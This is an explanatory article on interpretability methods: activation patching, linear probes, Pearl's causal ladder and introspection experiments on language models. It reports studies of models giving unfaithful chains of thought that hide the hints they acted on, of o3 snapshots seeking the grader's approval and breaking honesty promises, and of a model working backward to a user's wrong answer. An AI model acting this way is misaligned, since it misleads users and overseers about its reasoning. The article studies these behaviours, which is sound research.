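# Causal and correlational evidence in interpretability: what intervening on a model's internal states shows that observation does not

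## What is the difference between observing a model and intervening on it?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's input or internal state, made to see what else changes as a result. Observation is any study of the model without such a change, such as reading its outputs or the numbers it computes to produce them.

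The difference matters because several explanations usually fit the same observations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal could come from an internal concept of toxicity or from a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both mechanisms could produce nearly the same transcripts on ordinary prompts, but they would behave differently on unusual ones, where a mechanism based on toxicity itself is much more likely to keep working.

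### How a language model computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw the next token. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

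Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same across prompts. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position while it processes a text, so they vary with the prompt.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the picture of this process that most interpretability researchers now use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some position, then (leaving out a rescaling step) the update runs:

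x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part consists of several parallel heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, the MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

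Each component adds to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components in standard transformers communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. If an experimenter edits the stream after layer 10 at the fifth token, the edit can therefore affect only later layers at that token and the tokens after it during that pass. The experimenter knows the possible directions of causation in advance, which is uncommon in most sciences.

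The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore often look for meaning in directions, which are combinations of those numbers.

Researchers can read and overwrite a model's activations with ordinary software, because a model is a program and its activations are arrays in a computer's memory. They attach small functions called hooks to chosen points in the program, and a hook can record an activation as it passes or replace it before the next layer runs. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes several software libraries for this. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a service that runs such experiments remotely, on models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The main constraint is access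 to the weights, which outsiders generally lack for models that a company offers only as a service.

### Two distinctions that often get mixed up

An experimenter can either observe a model or intervene by changing something. The experimenter can also study either the model's behaviour, meaning the text that goes in and comes out, or its internals. These two choices are independent, so there are four kinds of study.

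| | Behaviour | Internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Observing** | Reading transcripts: count how often the model refuses requests of a certain kind | Probing: train a small classifier to predict refusal from the model's activations |
| **Intervening** | Changing a prompt: swap one word in a request and compare the answers | Activation patching: replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, and see whether the refusal changes |

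Whether evidence is causal depends on whether the researcher changed something, not on whether they looked inside the model. Changing one word of a prompt and rerunning the model is a causal experiment, even though it only measures behaviour. If the model refused the original prompt but doesn't refuse the new one, the change of word made the difference. The experiment doesn't show which internal changes were responsible, since a single new word can alter activations at every layer. Training a probe on the model's activations gives only correlational evidence, however accurate the probe is, because the researcher changes nothing in the model.

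Researchers have favored different methods in this table over time. According to the history by Mueller and colleagues, much early work intervened on inputs. Probing spread between 2017 and 2019, when transformers began to outperform older models and nobody could explain why. The first studies that altered activations appeared around the same time, and the approach became popular in 2020, after Vig and colleagues proposed scoring individual neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on the output.

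### Confounding

*Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a standard example to show how a correlation can mislead. A falling barometer predicts a storm but has no influence on the weather. Low atmospheric pressure causes both, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together when neither affects the other. Seeing the needle drop is therefore a reason to expect rain, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't make rain any more likely.

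*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) uses different notation for the two situations. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that one has observed x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that one has intervened to set x. For the barometer, P(storm | low reading) is well above the ordinary rate of storms, while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals the ordinary rate.

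The same thing can happen inside a language model. An internal state may predict the model's refusal accurately because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that affects both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position*, which argues that interpretability claims should meet the standards of causal inference.

Suppose half of a set of prompts are harmful requests, and an early layer encodes which ones. In a later layer, h is active on 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, perhaps because it tracks violent vocabulary. Through a separate pathway that doesn't involve h, the model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. A researcher who only observes the model will find that it refuses 86% of the time when h is active and 14% of the time when it is not, which suggests that h controls refusal. But a researcher who forces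 h on for every prompt will see a refusal rate of 50%, and one who forces it off will see the same rate. Here p(y | h) and p(y | do(h)) differ by 36 percentage points even though h has no effect on refusal.

Observation can sometimes recover the right answer. If the researcher knows the confounder z and has measured it, there is a formula for the causal effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

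In the invented case, this means calculating the refusal rate with h active separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then averaging the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is. This gives 50% without intervening on the model. Pearl illustrates the formula with a drug, recovery and the patient's sex, and cautions that the analyst has to assume z is the only common cause, which data on those three variables cannot confirm or refute.

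The assumption is hard to defend for a language model. Everything in a forward pass depends on the same prompt, so common causes are everywhere, and any of a vast number of directions in the earlier layers might affect both h and the refusal. An experimenter who overwrites h does not have to identify these causes, because the new value does not depend on the earlier layers. Whatever those layers encode can no longer make h and the refusal rise and fall together.

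### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Association is about what goes with what, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about the effects of acting, such as what will happen to sales if a shop doubles a price. Past sales figures alone do not settle that, because the price may have doubled before under quite different market conditions. Counterfactuals are about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether aspirin stopped a headache. Answers on a higher rung also settle questions on the rungs below, but the reverse does not hold, however much data there is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) contains a theorem that data from one rung almost always leave the answers on higher rungs undetermined.

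A little algebra from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why more data would not help. Let X be a property of the prompt, Y an activation, and Z the model's tendency to refuse, with U and V standing for everything else that varies. Suppose the truth is:

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the one for Z gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), in which Y no longer appears. Someone who treats this equation as the causal account will conclude that the activation has no effect on refusal, but will still predict every correlation among X, Y and Z correctly. The two accounts make different predictions only when someone sets Y directly. Z then changes by c for each unit of change in Y if the original pair of equations is right, and does not change if the rewritten equation is right.

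Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example for each rung of the ladder, starting with association. At this rung, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the layer's activations h predict the outcome y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. It does not support the claim that "the model represents refusal here" or that "this layer computes refusal".

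To intervene, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the refusal rate with the baseline. If the rate changes, intervening at this point affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other components might do the same job. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

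The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. The answer applies only to that forward pass, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions. Measuring an average effect cannot answer the question, because an edit that makes the model refuse more often across a thousand prompts may have no effect on this one.

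Joshi and colleagues place most experiments on language models no higher than the intervention rung of Pearl's causal ladder. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is whether it would have produced "Rome" if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, change the variable, and then recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. On their account, ordinary patching carries out only the second of these three steps.

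That objection seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without the intervention, whereas a doctor cannot rewind a patient and withhold the drug. The main thing left to hold fixed is the randomness in drawing tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this by treating the random draws as explicit variables, inferring values that would have produced the observed text, and reusing them after the intervention. The objection has more force when the claim concerns a concept, as in "had the model not taken this request to be harmful", because there is no agreed equation for how that concept enters the computation. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers.

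Published claims often imply a higher rung than the experiments behind them support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the same group found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported, commonly because of verbs such as "encodes". The group chose which rung each verb implied, so some of this gap is loose wording rather than faulty inference.

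### Why an intervention counts as the stronger test

The ladder rests on a philosophical view of causation called the interventionist account, which Woodward developed in a 2003 book. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed. Correlation is then only a sign of causation, and an experiment that changes X comes close to testing whether X meets the definition.

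Critics have called this account circular, since intervening on X already means causing X to change. Woodward concedes in his encyclopedia entry that the account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. The reply is that we can know that an action is a proper intervention on X without yet knowing whether X affects Y. Otherwise, we could not learn anything from experiments.

Woodward requires a proper intervention on X to be "surgical", meaning that if Y changes, it changes because of X. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by another route, as happens when a drug is inert but patients recover because swallowing the pill raised their hopes. Nothing that separately influences Y may affect how the experimenter sets X, which rules out checking the air pressure before setting the barometer. The other causes of Y must also stay as they were.

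Overwriting an activation meets these conditions very well when X is the activation itself. The new value replaces the old one, and the rest of the network changes only as a consequence. Steering meets them less strictly, because it adds a vector to the activation and the old value survives in the sum. But researchers are rarely interested in the vector itself. They usually want to study a concept such as harmfulness, and a vector taken from a harmful prompt may also carry that prompt's topic and tone. The edit may then change more than the concept, and the tone may be what causes a refusal. Joshi and colleagues add that an edit can change how the rest of the network processes what it receives, so a measured effect may partly reflect where the patch came from or how strongly it was applied.

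## What can a model's behaviour show about what happens inside it?

An outsider without access to a model's weights can usually study only its behaviour: its answers, written reasoning, and statements about itself. Different internal processes can produce the same text. A refusal, for example, could come from a concept of toxicity or from a superficial feature that correlates with it. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination.

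### Several ways to add two numbers

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, for 36 + 59, it answers 95. It could have memorised the answer, or it could have added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it instead uses parallel paths, which the company's researchers found by tracing the computation through the model's activations. One path estimates the sum, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. The model then combines the two results.

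The interpretability company Goodfire describes another mechanism, an addition module that works with remainders. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the remainder of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers; the first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4. With enough remainders, only one answer in the relevant range fits.

Someone who saw only correct sums could not tell these mechanisms apart. Mistakes might help, but not always. An adder that failed to carry would answer 85, and so would one whose rough estimate was ten too low.

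Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the researchers had found a different computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. They caution that their tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so they may have missed something. Still, a model could give this explanation whether or not it carries the 1, so the explanation is weak evidence of how it adds.

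Statements about inner experience raise the same problem. The forum essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a model spends most of its training predicting text by other authors. Knowing its own activations would hardly help it predict how a Reddit user will finish a sentence about mental imagery, and the "I" in that sentence does not refer to the model. Later training does reward text the model wrote itself, such as working code or correct proofs. The essay allows that some self-monitoring might help there, but finds no convincing account of why a model would need it.

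A model's use of introspective language is weak evidence that it can introspect. The training text is full of people describing their own minds, so a model with no access to its internal states could learn to write in the same way. This argument only concerns what we should expect models to write, so it can't show that they lack introspection.

### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

Psychologists ran into this problem with people much earlier. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collects experiments in which researchers changed something that affected people's responses and then asked them to explain those responses. In one, passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied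 that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

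These results show that people can be wrong about why they did something. To find out where the wrong explanations came from, Nisbett and Wilson asked a control group of observers, who had only read a description of an experiment, to guess which word pairs would have an effect. The observers' guesses resembled the students' own reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

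Nisbett and Bellows ran the most detailed version. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre, and the experimenters varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations.

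| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The last row is the most relevant to language models. The readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups could have relied on a common theory of what makes someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' guesses.

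Research on language models has a similar standard, called privileged access. A model has privileged access to a state if its reports use information about the state that an outsider could not get from the input alone.

The human evidence is more mixed than the fame of the 1977 paper suggests. Critics objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis of its data suggested that participants had some introspective access. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes,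 and 0.57 in a study of films.

Morris and colleagues also gave observers a better chance than Nisbett and Wilson had. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate guesses. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People apparently have some privileged access to how they make such choices. Nisbett and Wilson's general pessimism about people therefore seems too strong, but comparing participants with observers is still the right control.

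### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can partly test faithfulness without looking inside the model, by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Cues like these lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the cue and often argued for the wrong answer on other grounds.

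In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's remark that a professor favoured one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

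More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They looked for reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. On tasks designed to elicit this reasoning, the snapshots wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning the grader.

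Adding a hint to a prompt is a controlled change, so the results support a causal conclusion. If the answers shift by more than they would between ordinary reruns, the hint caused the shift, and a model's explanation that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete. But the transcripts don't show why the model left it out. The model may have no usable information about the hint's influence, or training may have discouraged it from mentioning such things.

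A model's mention of the hint is also only weak evidence that its explanation is faithful. These experiments usually have no equivalent of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. A second model that read the same prompt, including a professor's opinion, might also guess that the opinion had affected the answer. The test is therefore much better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

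An example from Anthropic shows what looking inside a model can add to behavioural evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do without a calculator, and multiply the result by 5. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one. This behavioural evidence shows that the reasoning depended on the hint. The trace of the activations showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to find the intermediate result it needed.

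### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. They trained a model to answer questions about its own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to some prompt would be. They then trained a different model on the first one's actual behaviour and compared the two on new prompts. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage held on simple questions like these but not on more complex tasks.

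This is a good result by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since the observer had plenty of data and still did worse. There are two reasons for caution about what it means. The first is that the observer might do worse simply because it is a different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily.

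The other concerns how the model makes its prediction. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), as Binder and colleagues did, that a model could internally compute the response it would give and read off its second character. This would count as privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the prompt can't do the same. But answering the question and extracting a character doesn't require any representation of the model's own processing, which Singh and colleagues consider necessary for introspection in the strong sense.

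Song and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing models that are almost the same. They studied 21 models with openly available weights, including copies of OLMo, an open research model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their main experiment concerned grammar. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, of which only one is grammatical, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

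Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question such as which sentence is better English

In the first line, P is the probability the model gives the sentence itself. In the second, it is the probability of each possible reply. Here the researchers averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel any bias towards one position. They then correlated the stated preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including when A and B were the same model.

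If a model uses its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its statements should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. A closer match alone would not be enough evidence, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles others, so the researchers looked for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts. They found none in the grammar experiment or in a second experiment on predicting the next word. In the grammar experiment, only pairs of unrelated models differed significantly from a model paired with itself.

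The design is weak when two models have nearly identical probabilities, because even perfect self-knowledge would then give A only a small advantage over its twin. But perfect self-knowledge would also make the two measures agree closely within each model. Their agreement was only around 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, even though models did well on the grammar task by both measures.

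The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. A reasonable reading is that training can produce some self-prediction, but a model's ordinary judgements about language are not reports of its own probabilities.

### Do models report their own activations?

In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can report their own internal activations. They gave a model short first-person descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and recorded its activations. They scored each sentence by how far its activations pointed in a chosen direction, then gave it one of two labels based on its score. Next, they prompted the model with a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, Ji-An and colleagues took correct answers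 as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

The labels may also be predictable from the sentences. Some of the directions came from a classifier trained to detect ethical violations. One group of sentences therefore contains the bad deeds, and a model could label new sentences correctly from that pattern, without using its activations from the earlier run. Other directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these may also correspond to some visible property of the text.

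Singh and colleagues tested both possibilities. They first shuffled the ethics labels before training the classifier, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction unrelated to ethics. A model that could read its own activations might still have managed the task, because that direction is just as real a feature of them. Instead, accuracy fell almost to what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

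For the other directions, they trained a simple classifier on the words' embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. This classifier, which corresponds to Nisbett and Wilson's observer, matched or beat the model's own predictions.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a related study of conflicts between a fact the model had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is. The researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly each answer figured in its processing, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. For the learned answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier given only the embeddings of the two names ("France" and "Rome" in this example), with no information about whether the prompt contained a false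 claim, was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out privileged access in another version of these tasks. The shuffled labels might also be hard to learn from examples for reasons unrelated to introspection. But the original successes are no longer evidence of privileged access, since a classifier with no access to the model's later computation did at least as well. One way to remove the shortcut is to give the model an internal state that the prompt doesn't reveal, which is the idea behind concept injection.

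### What behaviour does establish

Behaviour is good evidence of capabilities. If a model reliably adds numbers in problems it has not seen before, it can add, whatever mechanism it uses. Failure is harder to interpret. In the grammar experiment by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities than when they asked the models for a judgement, while larger models did better when asked. A researcher who only asked for judgements would have underestimated what the smaller models had learned.

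Controlled changes to the prompt also establish the effects of inputs, as in the hint experiments. With the right design, behavioural experiments can reveal a disposition, meaning what a model would tend to do under conditions that may not have come up yet. For example, Højmark and colleagues studied whether training had made o3 pursue the grader's approval, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, rather than do what users and developers want. They call either form reward-seeking. Ordinary transcripts can't settle this, because when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what users and developers want.

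The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model different beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models respond, so that the copies would have no example to imitate. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a model may recognise the test and choose whatever it expects the evaluator to want.

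The beliefs had to conflict because changing only one party's preference had caused a problem in earlier trials. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. The model changed its behaviour even though it had no separate goal of following EU law.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A snapshot from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 for the late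 snapshot and by about two for the early one.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. They also tested a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

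Across 14 coding evaluations, snapshots of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against other parties as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were just more responsive to the documents in general.

The size of the effect in the promise task is less certain. With either set of documents, the early snapshot broke promises much less often than usual, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The researchers also can't rule out an unnoticed difference in how the documents present the two parties. The findings apply to coding tasks and to a version of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

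Within those limits, this is strong evidence that the late snapshot's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. This claim is causal, but the researchers did not need to read any activations to support it. They have not shown where the model stores the belief, or whether it uses the belief when it breaks the promise. The belief might instead have changed the model's habits during the extra training, in which case no representation of the grader would need to be active when it acts.

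## What does it prove that information can be read from a model's activations?

The experiments on o3 did not show where the model stores what it has learned about the grader. Researchers could look for it by training a probe on the activations, but a successful probe would show only that the information can be decoded from them. The probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

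### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer encodes the truth of a statement. They run the model on many statements that they have labelled true (y = 1) or false (y = 0), and save the activation vector h at one layer and token position each time. The model's weights stay fixed. For each activation, the probe computes a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

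The term w · h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of this quantity over all the examples:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If there are more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and a softmax replaces σ. The researchers then test the probe on examples they kept out of training. Accuracy needs a baseline, because if 86% of the words in a text are not names, a probe that always answers "not a name" will be right 86% of the time. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

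Researchers often use a linear probe to limit how much the probe itself can compute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough classifier can learn any task from it. The classifier might then be computing something that the model never computed. A linear probe's weights w also form a direction in activation space, so researchers can try to steer the model with them.

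### A copied bit

Consider a network with two hidden units that both copy an input bit x, and an output that depends only on the second:

h₁ = x

h₂ = x

output = h₂

A probe on h₁ predicts both x and the output with 100% accuracy. But ablating h₁ (setting it to 0) leaves the output unchanged for every input. Ablating h₂ makes the output always 0, which is wrong whenever x is 1. A probe on h₂ would also score 100%, so we can't tell from the two scores which unit the output depends on. h₁ predicts the output because the input bit x causes both, just as air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm.

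Unused copies are likely in real transformers, because information can stay in the residual stream after the last component that needed it.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a similar example to warn against the opposite mistake, concluding that the network does not use x because ablating h₁ changes nothing. The ablation shows only that the network does not need the copy of x in h₁, and in this example it uses x through h₂.

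### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only do well by memorising the tag for each word.

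A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

A control task helps to show that the information is in the activations, but not that the model needs it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense using both past- and present-tense sentences. In one comparison, the probe scored 82.2% on a network trained only on the past tense and 82.4%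 on one trained on mixed tenses, where guessing would score 50%.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, both scores fell to about 61%, still above chance. In an artificial task, a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained the letter "c", which the researchers had inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

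Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses information, by deleting that information from its activations. They studied BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words. After training a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, they removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

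Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, with the word itself visible. All results in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
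| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. But removing information about where phrases start and end did no damage, although probes could find these boundaries more than 80% of the time. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 random directions out of BERT's 768 was almost as harmful.

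Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only six properties and their baselines differ widely. The rank correlation is about 0.77 between how far the probe outperforms always guessing the most common label and how far word-prediction performance falls after removal.

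The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can ignore decodable information, but only at this point in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

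### Is the best direction for reading also the best for steering?

There is a statistical reason to expect a probe's direction to differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose one number in an activation is y + n, where y is the concept and n is irrelevant variation, such as the length of the sentence. Another number is just n. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly y, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number, so changing the concept moves the activation in the direction (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number.

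Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, a common choice of concept vector. The matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction compensates for irrelevant variation, as the best probe did in the example above. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same effect on predictions for unrelated text.

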